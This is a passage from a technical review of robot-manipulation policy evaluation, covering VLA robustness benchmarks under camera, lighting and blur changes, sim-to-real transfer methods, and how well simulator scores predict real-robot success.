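*RoboCasa-Shift* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) fixed the size of each change before running any policy. It tested NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5 on long tasks in simulated kitchens, such as washing lettuce or stacking bowls in a cabinet. Of 16 candidate tasks, it kept the four that the model completed in at least 12 of 20 unchanged runs. Each changed run was paired with an unchanged run that had the same objects, the same initial state and the same random numbers inside the policy, so any difference in outcome came from the change. Each condition had 80 runs, and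 the model succeeded in 73.8% of the unchanged ones. The table gives the percentage points lost.

| Change (mild, medium, severe) | Mild | Medium | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light dimmed to 80%, 60%, 40% | 1.2 | −2.5 | 2.5 |
| Scene camera turned by up to 2°, 6°, 10° | 0 | 18.8 | 13.8 |
| Robot base shifted, typically by 2, 5, 10 cm and as many degrees | 7.5 | 15.0 | 26.3 |
| Increasing blur | 18.8 | 51.3 | 73.8 |

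The severe camera turn caused a smaller loss than the medium one, but the difference is only four runs out of 80 and may well be noise. In the pan-soaking task, the loss grew with each increase in severity, from 0 to 25 to 35 points. The safer reading is that the loss from a moved camera can level off, so a test at one severity is a poor guide to the loss at another.

Blur lowered success the most, even though it moves nothing. At the severe setting, the policy never succeeded, and all 59 runs that had succeeded with sharp images failed before the first step of the task. Changes in appearance therefore have mild effects only while the image still shows where things are. The blur also affected every camera, while the camera turn did not affect the wrist view.

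In the paired runs, dimming the light to 40% lowered the success rate by only 2.5 points, or two runs out of 80, but 18 runs had a different outcome. Ten went from success to failure and eight from failure to success. Many runs were evidently close to the line between success and failure, so a small disturbance could change the result in either direction.

These results come from one model on four tasks. Wang, Liu and colleagues also tested two other released models, but these completed only 1 and 2 of 40 runs with no conditions changed, too few to measure a loss.

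### Policies that start with low scores

The same difficulty affects *Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, 2026), which covers the widest range of tasks and changes of these benchmarks. It has 28 simulated tasks for one-armed and two-armed robots, from lifting a cube to plugging in a charger. It applies 19 kinds of change, including colours, textures, camera position, object size, starting positions and all changes at once, with 200 trials for each task and change.

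One study compared π0.5 with ACT, a much smaller policy that learns from task demonstrations alone, without a large pretrained backbone. Both learned from 100 demonstrations per task, recorded under unchanged conditions. ACT did better when nothing changed, averaging 29.2% success on the one-armed tasks and 44.5% on the two-armed ones, against 21.2% and 12.6% for π0.5. Visual changes lowered ACT's average success by about 29 percentage points on both sets of tasks, and π0.5's by only 8 to 10.

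Morgan and colleagues suggest that π0.5 lost less because its pretrained vision system is larger, but the low starting scores make that hard to judge. They tried to limit this problem by averaging only over tasks with at least 10% success before the change. It is also not always clear whether a reported drop is in percentage points or relative to the starting score. Both policies were sensitive to changes in the objects' starting positions, especially with two arms. Some changes made a task easier, such as using a larger banana, which is simpler to scoop up.

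Morgan and colleagues also checked the benchmark against a physical robot. They rebuilt five of the one-armed tasks, trained an ACT policy on 60 real demonstrations per task, and ran 20 trials in each of seven conditions. Across the 35 combinations of task and condition, the simulated scores accounted for about half of the variation in the real ones (R² = 0.49). The simulator was better at predicting relative losses. When they divided each score by the score under unchanged conditions, simulation and reality differed by 12.3 points on average.

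The seven conditions tested on hardware covered colours, lighting, object size and a missing instruction, but not camera position or starting positions. The hardware check therefore provides no evidence for the simulated results on these geometric changes, where the losses are largest.

### The same tests on physical robots

*Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Zhang, Qi and Zheng, 2025) compared four models on ALOHA, a mobile robot with two arms. The tasks were wiping a plate with a sponge, putting a sponge into a pot, unzipping a laptop bag and folding a pair of shorts. The team kept the lighting and the white tabletop constant and changed only the objects and their positions. The paper reports these average success rates over the four tasks.

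| Model | Familiar objects and positions | Familiar objects, new positions | New objects, new positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 72.3% | 66.8% | 58.5% |
| ACT | 48.3% | 17.8% | 5.5% |
| RDT-1B | 13.5% | 6.8% | 6.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 13.0% | 6.5% | 6.0% |

The plate task shows most clearly that scores under familiar conditions can mislead. ACT succeeded in 86% of trials and π0 in 87%, but when the plate and sponge were in new positions, ACT fell to 36% and π0 only to 85%. When the objects were also new, the rates were 12% and 81%. π0 dropped more on the harder tasks, and its success at unzipping the bag fell from 67% to 37%.

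OpenVLA-OFT and RDT-1B, a one-billion-parameter model for two-armed robots, lost only about 7 points, but that was half of their already low scores. In roughly 80% of trials with new positions, they moved the gripper to about the right place and then narrowly missed the object, sometimes by less than a centimetre. A slightly wrong conversion from image to position can easily produce an error of that size.

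The team trained π0 and ACT separately for each task but trained the other two models on all tasks together, so the comparison mixes differences between models with differences in training. The paper also gives 50 trials per task, model and condition, but it reports a rate of 87%, which is impossible with exactly 50 trials. Neither problem could explain the very large differences, but either might explain differences of a few points.

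Huang and colleagues moved the camera on a physical robot. They recorded 70 demonstrations of each of three tasks with three cameras at once, fine-tuned π0.5 on all three views, and hid the wrist image, as in the simulation. They then tested the policy from the three training positions and from three new ones: farther away, rotated around the table, and higher up with a steeper view. The table shows successes out of 30 trials per task.

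| Task | Training positions | New positions | New positions, with the consistency penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a laptop lid | 30 | 26 | 30 |
| Putting a battery into a box | 25 | 17 | 23 |
| Taking headphones off a stand | 25 | 5 | 14 |
| All tasks | 80 of 90 | 48 of 90 | 67 of 90 |

Success from the new positions ranged from 87% for the laptop to 17% for the headphones, although the battery and headphone tasks had equal success rates before the change. The most likely reason is that the tasks need different amounts of precision. A laptop lid is large, and its hinge guides the movement, so a gripper that arrives a few centimetres off can still close it. The headphone band is thin, and Huang and colleagues report that the new views partly hide it and make its depth hard to judge. From the high position, the policy without the penalty failed all ten attempts at the headphones.

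This was also a milder test than most robots would face, because the policy had learned from three viewpoints. A policy trained on demonstrations from one camera would probably lose more performance if that camera moved.

### What these tests leave out

The tests mostly change one thing at a time, whereas a new home changes the camera height, light, table and objects together. Combined changes can cause a larger loss than the separate results suggest. In LIBERO-Plus, OpenVLA-OFT kept about 61% of its successes when the camera moved and 79% when the images were noisy. If the two effects were independent, it would keep about 49% with both. Fei and colleagues tested the model on pairs of changes, with 2,000 trials per pair, and it consistently did worse than this kind of calculation predicts.

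π0.5, the most robust model in IndustrialVLA-Bench, averages 85% success across six changes applied separately. By the same calculation, it would succeed about 44% of the time if all six occurred at once and their effects were independent. The paired results suggest that the actual rate would be lower.

Researchers also choose which changes to test and how large to make them. Turning a camera by 10 degrees and dimming a light to 40% can't be measured on a common scale, so the finding that cameras matter more than lighting partly depends on the ranges they chose. An average over six changes weights them equally, even though a camera bolted to the robot's body may never move and the light changes every evening. None of these studies measured how often each change occurs where robots work. The simulations also leave out much of what a home contains. Morgan and colleagues note that theirs has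 no cloth or other soft objects.

Most of the policies had been fine-tuned on the same suite that the researchers then altered, so the losses reflect that narrow fine-tuning as well as the limits of the pretrained model. The results are still relevant to buyers, because a company that records demonstrations in one room with one fixed camera will create the same weakness. But they are a poor guide to how models trained in many homes perform in a new home without further training.

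Developers can also train on the tested changes, as the OpenVLA-OFT retraining did, which makes a high LIBERO-Plus score almost as hard to interpret as a high LIBERO score. To check for this, Huang and colleagues withheld some camera positions from training. Their consistency penalty still helped when the camera moved farther around the table or farther away than in any training pair. But after training with the camera raised by 8 degrees, the policy did worse with the penalty than without it when the camera was raised by 15 degrees.

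## Policies trained in simulation and run on real robots

Most of the controlled tests above kept the policy inside a simulator. A policy trained in simulation and then run on a physical robot encounters many differences at once, and engineers cannot list them all beforehand. Developers accept this because a simulator can run thousands of robots in parallel, faster than real time.

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the reality gap from the performance gap. The reality gap is the difference between the simulator and the world in how things move and what the sensors record. The performance gap is the difference between a policy's results in simulation and in the real world. No simulator eliminates the reality gap, but the performance gap can still be small if the policy tolerates the differences.

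### Where simulators depart from reality

The table lists the main simplifications that Aljalbout and colleagues describe and the symptoms that tend to follow.

| Part of the simulator | Usual simplification | Likely result on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Contact and friction | Objects touch at points, and friction follows a simple rule | A grasp that held in simulation slips |
| Materials | Objects and robot parts never bend | Odd behaviour with soft objects |
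| Motors | Full torque arrives instantly | Jerky, late or unstable movement, especially at speed |
| Battery | Voltage never drops | Too little torque for the intended movement |
| Control electronics and communication | Commands arrive on time and unaltered | Hidden filters and delays change the movement |
| Cameras and other sensors | Ideal lenses and simple random noise | Failure on real images and readings |
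| Scenes | Tidy rooms and simplified shapes | Collisions with things the simulator left out |
| People | A few predefined movements | Reliance on human behaviour that doesn't occur |

Rendering errors affect a policy's inputs, so a real cup may not look like any cup in the training images. Physics errors affect the results of its actions. They are most dangerous in reinforcement learning, where a policy learns by trial and error to earn a reward, because it can learn to exploit a flaw in the simulator. For example, it might adopt a grip that holds only with the simulated friction. A policy that imitates simulated demonstrations has less opportunity to do this, although the demonstrations themselves may succeed only in the simulator.

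### Matching the simulator to the robot

System identification means adjusting a simulator until it reproduces measurements from the real machine. Engineers send the robot a series of commands and record what moves. They replay the commands in the simulator and compute the replay error

E = (1/T) Σ ‖s_sim − s_real‖²

where s is the state of the robot and its surroundings at each of T moments. They then change the simulated masses, friction and delays until the error is small, train the policy, test it on the robot and often repeat the cycle.

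Different simulator settings can fit the same measurements. If a robot slowly pushes a block across a table against a resistance of 3.9 newtons, the block could have a mass of 1 kg and a friction coefficient of 0.4, or a mass of 2 kg and a coefficient of 0.2. The simulator would predict the push correctly with either pair of values, but with the wrong pair, its prediction of the force needed to lift the block would be off by a factor of two.

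Sometimes no simulator settings can match the real robot's movements, for instance when the simulator treats a soft arm as rigid. Engineers can then train a network on the differences between simulated and real movements and add its corrections to the simulator. Aljalbout and colleagues cite examples from fast drones and soft pneumatic arms.

### Domain randomisation and its price

Domain randomisation varies the simulator's physics and appearance widely during training, in the hope that reality falls somewhere within the range. The policy π is trained to maximise its average return

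J(π) = E_ξ [ E ( Σ γ^t r_t ) ]

where ξ is one draw of the simulator's settings (friction, mass, delay, lighting and so on), r_t is the reward at step t, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The inner average covers repeated runs under one draw, and the outer average covers all the draws. When the policy learns by imitation, the average imitation error takes the place of the return.

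The drawback is that one policy has to suit every randomly drawn condition, which can make it over-cautious. For example, when a two-fingered gripper lifts a 200-gram cup, each finger must press with at least 1.96/(2μ) newtons, where μ is the friction coefficient. That is 1.2 newtons if μ = 0.8 and 4.9 newtons if μ = 0.2. To be sure of lifting the cup, a policy that cannot detect how slippery it is must always press with 4.9 newtons, four times what the roughest cup needs. If the cups buckle at 3 newtons, no single force works for all of them. With μ spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.8, even the best single force would fail to lift about a fifth of the cups.

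A policy with a memory can partly avoid this drawback, because it can infer from the first moments of contact how the object behaves and adjust. Engineers also have to choose the ranges, which can take a lot of human effort (Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues, 2025, *Sim-and-Real Co-Training*).

### OpenAI's Rubik's cube hand

The best-known early success on a difficult handling task shows how long this effort can take. In May 2017, OpenAI began trying to solve a Rubik's cube with a humanlike robot hand. The team solved the cube in simulation by July 2017, but a year later the physical hand could only manipulate a block.

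By October 2019, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, had successfully used a policy trained only in simulation to manipulate a Rubik's Cube with a real robot hand. They trained it with automatic domain randomisation, which starts with a narrow range of simulated conditions and widens it as the policy improves. The policy also had a memory, and it showed signs of adapting to the conditions it met while running. According to the newsletter item *Cube Controversy*, the hand could still manipulate the cube with two fingers tied together or while wearing a glove, although neither condition had appeared in training.

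The hand was much less reliable than the videos suggested. OpenAI reported a 60% success rate on scrambles that took 15 face rotations to undo, and 20% on the hardest scrambles, which took 26. A stall or a dropped cube counted as a failure. If every rotation carried the same independent risk, the 60% figure would imply about 41% success on the hardest scrambles, so the hand did worse on them than the simple formula for long tasks predicts, unless the difference is noise. Critics also accused OpenAI of overstating its claim to have taught the robot to solve the cube, since the robot learned only the handling and a conventional algorithm worked out which faces to turn.

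Later projects have tried to rely less on the simulator's accuracy. *Sim2Real VLA* (2026) presents a model trained only on synthetic data and designed to ignore visual features that don't affect the movement. Its tests covered two-armed, dexterous and long tasks. In *Object-Centric Residual RL for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real VLA Enhancement* (2026), a small network learns in simulation to correct a VLA's movements. The network receives a compact description of the objects instead of camera images, so rendering errors don't affect it.

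### Mixing in real demonstrations

Many developers no longer insist on simulation alone. In co-training, the policy learns from simulated and real demonstrations together, and the training loss (the error that training reduces) is

L = α L_sim + (1 − α) L_real

where α is the probability of drawing a training example from the simulated data. *HyperSim* (2026) describes α = 1 as the zero-shot case, in which the policy gets no real data, and sets α slightly below 1 when a few real demonstrations are available.

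The weighting matters because simulated demonstrations are much easier to produce than real ones and can greatly outnumber them. Suppose a team has 50 real demonstrations of a task and 3,000 simulated ones of the same length. Without weighting, under 2% of the training examples would be real. With α = 0.9, 10% would be real, and training would use each real demonstration about seven times as often as each simulated one.

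Maddukuri and colleagues tested co-training, which combines simulated and real data, on a robot arm in a kitchen, with 50 real demonstrations per task, and on a humanoid at a table, with 20 per task. Software generated most of the simulated data by cutting a few dozen human demonstrations into segments, shifting each segment to fit new object positions and joining the pieces. The simulated scenes only loosely resembled the real ones, but adding the simulated data improved real-world performance by an average of 38%.

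### Rebuilding real rooms in simulation

Another remedy is to build the simulation from the room where the robot will work. *WorldComposer* (Lu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) starts with a 360-degree photograph, which a generative model turns into a three-dimensional scene with two layers, one that produces realistic images and one that provides solid surfaces for the physics engine. The software flattens the work surface, aligns the simulated camera and robot with the real ones, and inserts simulated versions of the objects. It then makes altered copies of the scene, called digital cousins, with different furniture styles, lighting and objects.

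They tested the resulting policies on a pair of low-cost robot arms. The table gives average real-world success rates.

| Training demonstrations | New scenes | New objects |
|---|---|---|
| 50 real | 33% | 27% |
| 50 simulated, in the rebuilt scene | 33% | 25% |
| 100 real | 37% | 35% |
| 50 real + 50 simulated, varied lighting and textures | 48% | 40% |
| 50 real + 50 simulated, digital cousins | 55% | 48% |

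Variety seems to have mattered more than realism. Policies trained on an exact copy of the scene did about as well as those trained on the real one, while policies trained on altered copies did better than those trained on twice as many real demonstrations. But digital cousins beat ordinary randomisation of lighting and textures by only 7 or 8 points, and Lu and colleagues ran 20 real trials per configuration, so the evidence for that advantage is weak. Photographs also don't show an object's weight or friction, so rebuilding a room from them improves the simulated images more than the simulated physics.

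### Why walking transfers better than handling

Simulation-only training has worked particularly well for moving the robot's own body. Aljalbout and colleagues point to four-legged robots that cross rough ground, two-legged walkers, and drones that beat human champions in races. *Introducing Helix 02*, an announcement from the humanoid-robot company Figure, describes a balance controller, System 0, that learned entirely in simulation to follow over 1,000 hours of recorded human motion. It trained in more than 200,000 parallel environments with extensive domain randomisation. It reads the robot's joints and body motion and commands the motors 1,000 times a second.

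Figure says the controller transferred directly to real robots. Its main evidence is a video of a humanoid unloading and reloading a dishwasher for four minutes, and the announcement gives no fall rate or number of attempts.

Several features of walking probably help. A balance controller like this one uses no camera images, so rendering errors cannot affect it. Engineers can measure the robot's own body, which changes little from day to day, whereas every new object in a kitchen has its own weight, shape and surface. Walking also usually tolerates a foot landing a centimetre off, while inserting a plug fails if it misses the socket by that much. Finally, the robot can stumble thousands of times in simulation and learn to recover.

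Handling objects depends on contact physics, which simulators approximate worst. Fingers stick, slip and let go in quick succession, and the object may deform. The robot hand that manipulated a cube shows that policies for such tasks can transfer, but its success rate was far below what a useful robot would need.

### A large test of transfer for VLAs

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, measured which remedies for the sim-to-real gap help a VLA. They trained OpenVLA-OFT on 100 simulated demonstrations per task, with no real data, and ran it on a real two-armed robot. The five tasks were pressing a bell, placing a cup on a coaster, hitting a block with a hammer, stacking two bowls and picking up two bottles. The robot had one forward-facing camera and no wrist camera.

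The team varied five things in simulation: background textures, lighting, clutter on the table, camera position (by up to 1 cm) and table height (by up to 3 cm). The simulated tests used conditions absent from training. On the real robot, the team changed the tablecloth, the lighting, the objects, the clutter and the objects' positions. They tested each version of the policy in 1,560 real trials and ran more than 10,000 in total. The success rates in the table are averages over the five tasks.

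| Training in simulation | Simulated tests | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| No variation | 19.4% | 7.2% |
| Clutter varied | 21.8% | 8.4% |
| Lighting varied | 26.0% | 12.9% |
| Background varied | 27.4% | 15.4% |
| Camera position varied | 32.6% | 20.8% |
| Table height varied | 38.6% | 26.6% |
| Height, camera and background varied | 46.2% | 34.2% |
| All five varied | 52.8% | 37.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, no variation | 53.4% | 33.4% |
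| Reinforcement learning, with variation | 70.8% | 42.8% |

Varying the table height or camera position during training helped much more than varying the lighting or background, which agrees with the controlled tests. The real trials did not deliberately move the camera or table. The variation probably helped anyway because the simulated camera and table never exactly matched the real ones, and a policy trained with only one table height and camera position could not handle the difference.

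Changing the conditions at every simulation step, instead of only at the start of each run, raised the real-world success rate from 20.8% to 26.7% for camera position and from 15.4% to 21.0% for backgrounds. It added less than one percentage point for lighting.

Success also rose with image quality. With all five factors varied, the policy succeeded in 37.8% of real trials after training on the most realistic images, 30.2% after training on medium-quality images and 15.2% after training on low-quality ones. Jin and colleagues call the gain beyond medium quality marginal, though it was 18 percentage points on the cup task.

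Jin and colleagues also trained a policy with unrealistic simulated physics, cutting friction from 0.5 to 0.001 and gravity to about half a per cent of its real value. Average real success fell only to 30.1%, although it dropped from 23.8% to 11.9% on the bottles and from 11.5% to 2.7% on the hammer. This doesn't show that physics is unimportant, because the policy imitated recorded movements, which can remain roughly right even when the simulated objects behave strangely. A policy that learned by trial and error under the same physics might do far worse, but they did not test one.

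Reinforcement learning gave the best results but also the largest gap between simulation and reality, 28 points against 15 for the best imitation policy. On the hammer task, success fell from 72% in simulation to 16.2% on the robot. The policy may have learned behaviors that work only in the simulator, but the simulated and real tests also differed in their conditions, so the 28-point gap doesn't measure simulator error alone.

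The best version, an imitation policy trained with all five variations, failed in more than half of its real trials overall. It succeeded in 50% of trials in the standard set-up, 45% under new lighting and 24% with clutter on the table.

The large number of trials makes these averages more reliable than most in the field, but repeated trials of one trained policy don't measure how much the result would change if the team trained it again. The table above uses the rates in the main text because the detailed counts contain an error, with three rows for the bell task identical to the rows for the bottle task.

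### Sites beyond the developers' own laboratory

Jin and colleagues ran every real trial at their own site. Other teams can now train policies elsewhere and upload them, but the policies still run on the same robots in the same place. This allows a fair comparison of training methods, but it cannot show whether a policy that transfers to that laboratory would also work in another building.

The usual way of developing these systems makes the omission more serious. The general recipe in Aljalbout and colleagues' review ends with testing the policy in the target environment, adjusting the simulator based on the results and retraining. After a few rounds, the simulator is tuned to one room and one robot, and a good score there partly reflects the tuning. The same applies to rebuilt scenes, and to co-training when the real demonstrations come from the test room.

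Jin and colleagues also changed one real condition at a time, partly because an earlier study had found that most pairs of changes do not make each other worse. The LIBERO-Plus tests showed the opposite in simulation. Short test campaigns also miss slow changes such as gear wear and battery ageing, which simulators rarely include.

To measure the missing part, a team would have to finalize the simulator and the policy before choosing buildings it had never modelled, then run the robot there without further adjustment. To separate the sim-to-real gap from the lab-to-field gap, the team would also need to train a second policy on real demonstrations from the developers' laboratory and test it in the same buildings.

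## How well simulator scores predict real-robot scores

To find out whether they can trust a simulator's scores, developers run a paired evaluation. They test several policies, each on a real robot and in a simulated copy of its workspace, and compare the two sets of scores.

*SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the larger paired evaluations, using software that turns a video of a tabletop into a simulated scene. The researchers compared up to five policies on seven tasks with a one-armed robot, running each policy 25 times per task in both simulation and the real world. They used pretrained general-purpose policies without fine-tuning on four simpler tasks. For three harder, multi-step tasks, they fine-tuned three policies on 50 real demonstrations per task.

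### Two measures of agreement

Pearson's r measures how closely the paired scores follow a straight line. With x_i for policy i's real score, y_i for its simulated score, and x̄ and ȳ for the averages,

r = Σ (x_i − x̄)(y_i − ȳ) / √( Σ (x_i − x̄)² · Σ (y_i − ȳ)² )

Pearson's r equals 1 when simulator scores plotted against real scores lie exactly on a rising line, whatever the line's slope or height. A simulator that always gave half the real score would therefore have an r of 1.

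Mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) measures whether the simulator puts policies in the right order. It comes from SIMPLER, a simulator from 2024 for testing policies trained on real data. For N policies,

MMRV = (1/N) Σ_i max_j [ |x_i − x_j| if the two settings order i and j differently, otherwise 0 ]

For each policy, the formula looks at the pairs including that policy that the simulator ranks in the wrong order, and takes the largest difference in real-robot score among them. It therefore penalizes swapping two policies that differ by 50 points on the robot much more than swapping two that differ by 2. The best possible value is 0.

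Ranawaka and colleagues' dish-stacking task, in which the robot puts a bowl on a plate and a cup in the bowl, shows what the two measures miss.

| Policy | Real robot | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | 100% | 34% |
| π0.5 | 100% | 64% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 40% | 0% |

GR00T N1.6 came last both in simulation and on the real robot, so its ranking adds nothing to MMRV. The simulator put π0.5 ahead of π0, although they tied on the robot. MMRV weights each ranking error by the difference in real scores, which is zero for this pair. MMRV is therefore 0, and r is 0.88. Yet π0 scored 66 points lower in simulation than on the robot, and the simulated runs alone would suggest that GR00T N1.6 could not do the task at all.

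In the trash task, the robot opens a bin, drops in a cup and closes the lid. The three policies scored 20%, 48% and 0% on the robot and 0%, 4% and 0% in simulation, which gives an r of 0.91. The 4% is a single success in 25 runs. Without it, all three simulated scores would have been zero and r undefined.

Three policies are also too few to establish much on any one task, since a simulator that ranked them at random would get the order right one time in six. The averages over all seven tasks (r = 0.911, MMRV = 0.018) are better evidence.

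### Simulated scores can be too high or too low

*SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) compared simulated and real-world performance for four VLAs and a language-model agent on the SO-101, a 3D-printed arm whose parts cost about $120 to $150. The agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, writes code to move the arm and uses one of the four VLAs for grasping. Hickok fine-tuned the VLAs only on simulated demonstrations, then ran all five systems on 45 matching layouts in simulation and on a real table. The room with the real table did not appear in the training data.

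Sato, Matsushima and colleagues (2026), in *DREAM*, trained three kinds of policy on 100 real demonstrations per task and tested them in a reconstruction of the same workspace. Sedlacek, Yefanov and colleagues (2025), in *REALM*, took three VLAs trained on real data and tested them in a laboratory scene new to the models. They varied conditions such as object positions and scored task progress. X Square Robot's *X2Real Technical Report* (2026) presents a simulator with 44 tasks, which its developers checked with a model trained only on real data.

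| Simulator | Policies compared | Pearson's r | MMRV | Simulated scores compared with real ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimFoundry | 3 to 5 on each of 7 tasks | 0.911 (average) | 0.018 (average) | Far too low on three tasks, about right on average on four |
| SO-101 Bench | 5 | 0.90 | 0 | 9 to 31 points too high |
| DREAM | 3 on each of 2 tasks | 0.98 and 0.99 | 0 | 7 to 14 points too low, with one tie |
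| REALM | 3, in nearly 800 pairs of runs | High | Low | Close to equal |
| X2Real | 1 | 0.84 | – | – |

The X2Real figure measures something different from the others because it covers only one model. Its correlation can show whether the simulator identifies the harder tasks or conditions, but not whether it identifies the better policy. DREAM's errors of 7 to 14 points amount to only one or two runs, since Sato and colleagues ran 15 trials per policy and task. Each gap could be chance, but it probably isn't chance that five of the six point the same way.

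Simulator scores were too high in some studies and too low in others, mostly because the policies were trained in different settings. Hickok's VLAs were trained in the simulator and did worse on the real table, which was unfamiliar to them. The DREAM policies were trained on data from the real workspace, so the unfamiliar setting was the simulated reconstruction, where they scored lower than on the real robot.

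SimFoundry's results provide a better test of this explanation because Ranawaka and colleagues trained π0 and π0.5 both ways and tested every version on the same three tasks, in the same simulator and on the same robot. These are the average success rates.

| Training demonstrations | In the simulator | On the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 51% | 39% |
| Real | 21% | 63% |

The same simulator gave scores 12 points too high for one group of policies and 42 points too low for the other. The explanation also fits the four simpler tasks, where the general-purpose policies had no demonstrations from either setting. Their scores averaged 47% in simulation and 49% on the robot, though individual simulator scores were off by as much as 32 points.

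Differences between simulated and real objects also matter. In Hickok's tests, a trial fails if the robot pushes the bin more than half an inch, and the real bin was far lighter than the simulated one. One policy, GR00T N1.7, put a single object into the bin in all nine simulated trials but in only three of nine real ones. Hickok also shrank many of the larger simulated objects to 70–90% of their real size, which probably made them easier to grasp.

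In SimFoundry, much of the error on one task came from a drawer that the robot had to open, put a marker in and close. The three policies scored 4%, 20% and 0% in simulation, against 48%, 60% and 32% on the real robot. When Ranawaka and colleagues started the simulated runs with the drawer already open, the scores rose to 52%, 76% and 36%. They report that starting some runs partway through raised the average r on the three harder tasks from 0.90 to 0.95, but this compares a shortened simulated task with the full real one. Starting runs partway through is more useful for finding the step that the simulator gets wrong.

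Hickok recommends treating simulated success as an upper bound on real success. This bound is reasonable for policies trained in the same simulator, but the SimFoundry and DREAM results show that it fails for policies trained on real demonstrations.

### Correcting simulated scores with a few real trials

If a simulator's error is fairly consistent, a small number of real trials can measure it. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. The team runs a policy in simulation many times, picks a random sample of those layouts, runs the sampled layouts on the robot too, and calculates

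estimate = average of all simulated runs + average of (real − simulated) over the paired runs

Suppose a policy succeeds in 70% of 1,000 simulated runs. On 50 layouts run both in simulation and on the robot, it succeeds 66% of the time in simulation and 50% on the robot. The simulator was 16 points too high on those layouts, so the estimated real success rate is 70 − 16 = 54%. Equivalently, the estimate is the robot's 50% plus four points (70 − 66) to correct for the 50 layouts being slightly harder than average in simulation.

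The correction removes the simulator's average error, but it saves real trials only if the two settings tend to agree on individual runs. With N simulated runs and n pairs, the variance of the estimate is about

Var(simulated) / N + Var(real − simulated) / n

compared with Var(real) / n for the real trials alone. Extra simulated runs shrink only the first term. In the example, the number of layouts on which the outcomes differ decides whether the simulator helps.

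| Method | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|
| 50 real trials alone | ±14 points |
| Corrected, outcomes differ in 8 of 50 pairs | ±11 points |
| Corrected, outcomes differ in 20 of 50 pairs | ±17 points |

With 8 mismatches, the 50 real trials are as informative as about 86 real trials without the simulator. With 20, the team would have done better to ignore the simulator. The simulator helps only when fewer than roughly a quarter of the pairs are mismatched.

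In SO-101 Bench, the real and simulated outcomes differed in 67 of 225 pairs, or 30%. Within each policy, the variance of the real-minus-simulated difference averages about 0.25, against 0.19 for the real outcomes alone. With the simple correction, Hickok would therefore have needed about 30% more real trials, on average, to match the precision of real trials alone, even with unlimited simulated runs. Agreement ranged from 56% to 91% of pairs depending on the policy, so the correction would have helped for some policies and hurt for others.

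A common refinement protects against this. The team multiplies the simulator's contribution by a weight between 0 and 1, chosen from the pairs:

estimate = real average + weight × (average of all simulated runs − average of the paired simulated runs)

If a simulator predicts individual outcomes badly, the method gives it a weight near zero, and the estimate relies almost entirely on the real trials. In the example with 20 mismatches, the best weight is about 0.2, which saves only about 4% of the real trials. The method is therefore useful when a team already has a good simulator and can run thousands of trials in it with little effort. It doesn't help much when building the simulated scene takes more work than running another 50 trials on the robot.

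The paired layouts also have to be a fair sample of the conditions the team cares about. The team cannot safely reuse a correction measured for one policy on another, because the simulator's errors went in opposite directions for π0.5 trained on real demonstrations and π0.5 trained on simulated ones.

### Video models as simulators

Some developers replace the physics engine with a learned world model, a network that predicts video of the results of a robot's actions. The policy receives the predicted images in place of camera images and chooses its next actions, and the network predicts again. Developers do not have to model each object's shape or friction, and the images can look very realistic. Google's Gemini Robotics team has evaluated its policies in a simulator based on the video model Veo.

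Sedlacek and colleagues point out two drawbacks of world models. Researchers cannot exactly set an object's mass, its position or the lighting, which makes controlled tests difficult, and the network doesn't guarantee correct physics. Hickok cites a 2026 study which found that released world models often predict success for actions that failed on a real robot. Such errors are damaging in an evaluator. If a model showed every attempt succeeding, every policy would get the same score, and prediction-powered correction would return the average of the real trials. A world model has to pass the same paired tests as any other simulator.

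### Rankings transfer more often than success rates

In all of these studies that compared several policies, the simulator's ranking was close to the robot's. Hickok's order of five policies matched the robot's exactly, which would happen by chance once in 120 attempts. The exact match was partly luck, because the real scores were 29, 24, 11, 8 and 7 successes out of 45, and one more success for the last policy would have tied it with the fourth. Resampling the trials gives a 95% interval for MMRV of 0 to 0.169. Simulators are most useful for separating policies that differ widely.

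Agreement also depends on the set-up used to measure it. Hickok lists several other simulators with strong reported agreement, including RoboLab, a 2026 benchmark for general-purpose policies, but only in the settings their developers checked. SIMPLER did well in its original validation, but Hickok reports that a later study with five policies and 1,115 real runs found only weak agreement between the policies' rankings in SIMPLER and on the real robot. In another study that Hickok cites, the correlation (r) was 0.90 with carefully built objects and scenes and 0.51 with a default automatic reconstruction.

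Ranawaka and colleagues also tested their policies in PolaRiS, an earlier tool for evaluating policies in reconstructed scenes. Its average r was about 0.6 lower than SimFoundry's. On the task of putting a cup in a bowl, r was −0.40, so the policies that did better on the robot tended to do worse in simulation. This comparison is a little unfair to PolaRiS because its developers recommend briefly fine-tuning each policy on simulated data first. Ranawaka and colleagues skipped this step to test the policies unchanged.

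A simulator that ranks policies accurately can become less accurate once developers train for its benchmark. X Square Robot collected its training demonstrations in a plain green-screen booth and kept the test scenes separate to avoid rewarding memorisation, which LIBERO does. The best of the four policies it tested succeeded in 53.9% of simulated runs under conditions like those in training and 34.3% under new ones, so its simulated success rate depends on which conditions are reported.

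Simulators also predict which kinds of task are hard better than they predict the outcomes of individual episodes. Hickok trained one GR00T N1.6 policy on real demonstrations and another on simulated ones, then tested each in its own setting on 906 matched episodes. Across 15 combinations of task and object novelty, the two policies' success rates correlated at r = 0.86. Outcomes on individual episodes matched 66% of the time, compared with about 49% expected by chance. For placing one object next to another, they matched no more often than chance.

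Simulators are worst at predicting absolute reliability. Hickok's agent failed 16% of its simulated trials and 36% of its real ones. A team choosing which of its policies to test on hardware could accept that error, but a buyer who needs to know how often the robot will fail could not. Adjusting simulator scores by a fixed amount doesn't solve the problem, because even among the five systems in that study the error ranged from 9 to 31 percentage points.

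The real-robot tests in these comparisons also covered few settings. Sato and colleagues used one workspace, Sedlacek and colleagues used one laboratory scene, and Hickok used one room, so the agreement they found may not hold in other buildings.

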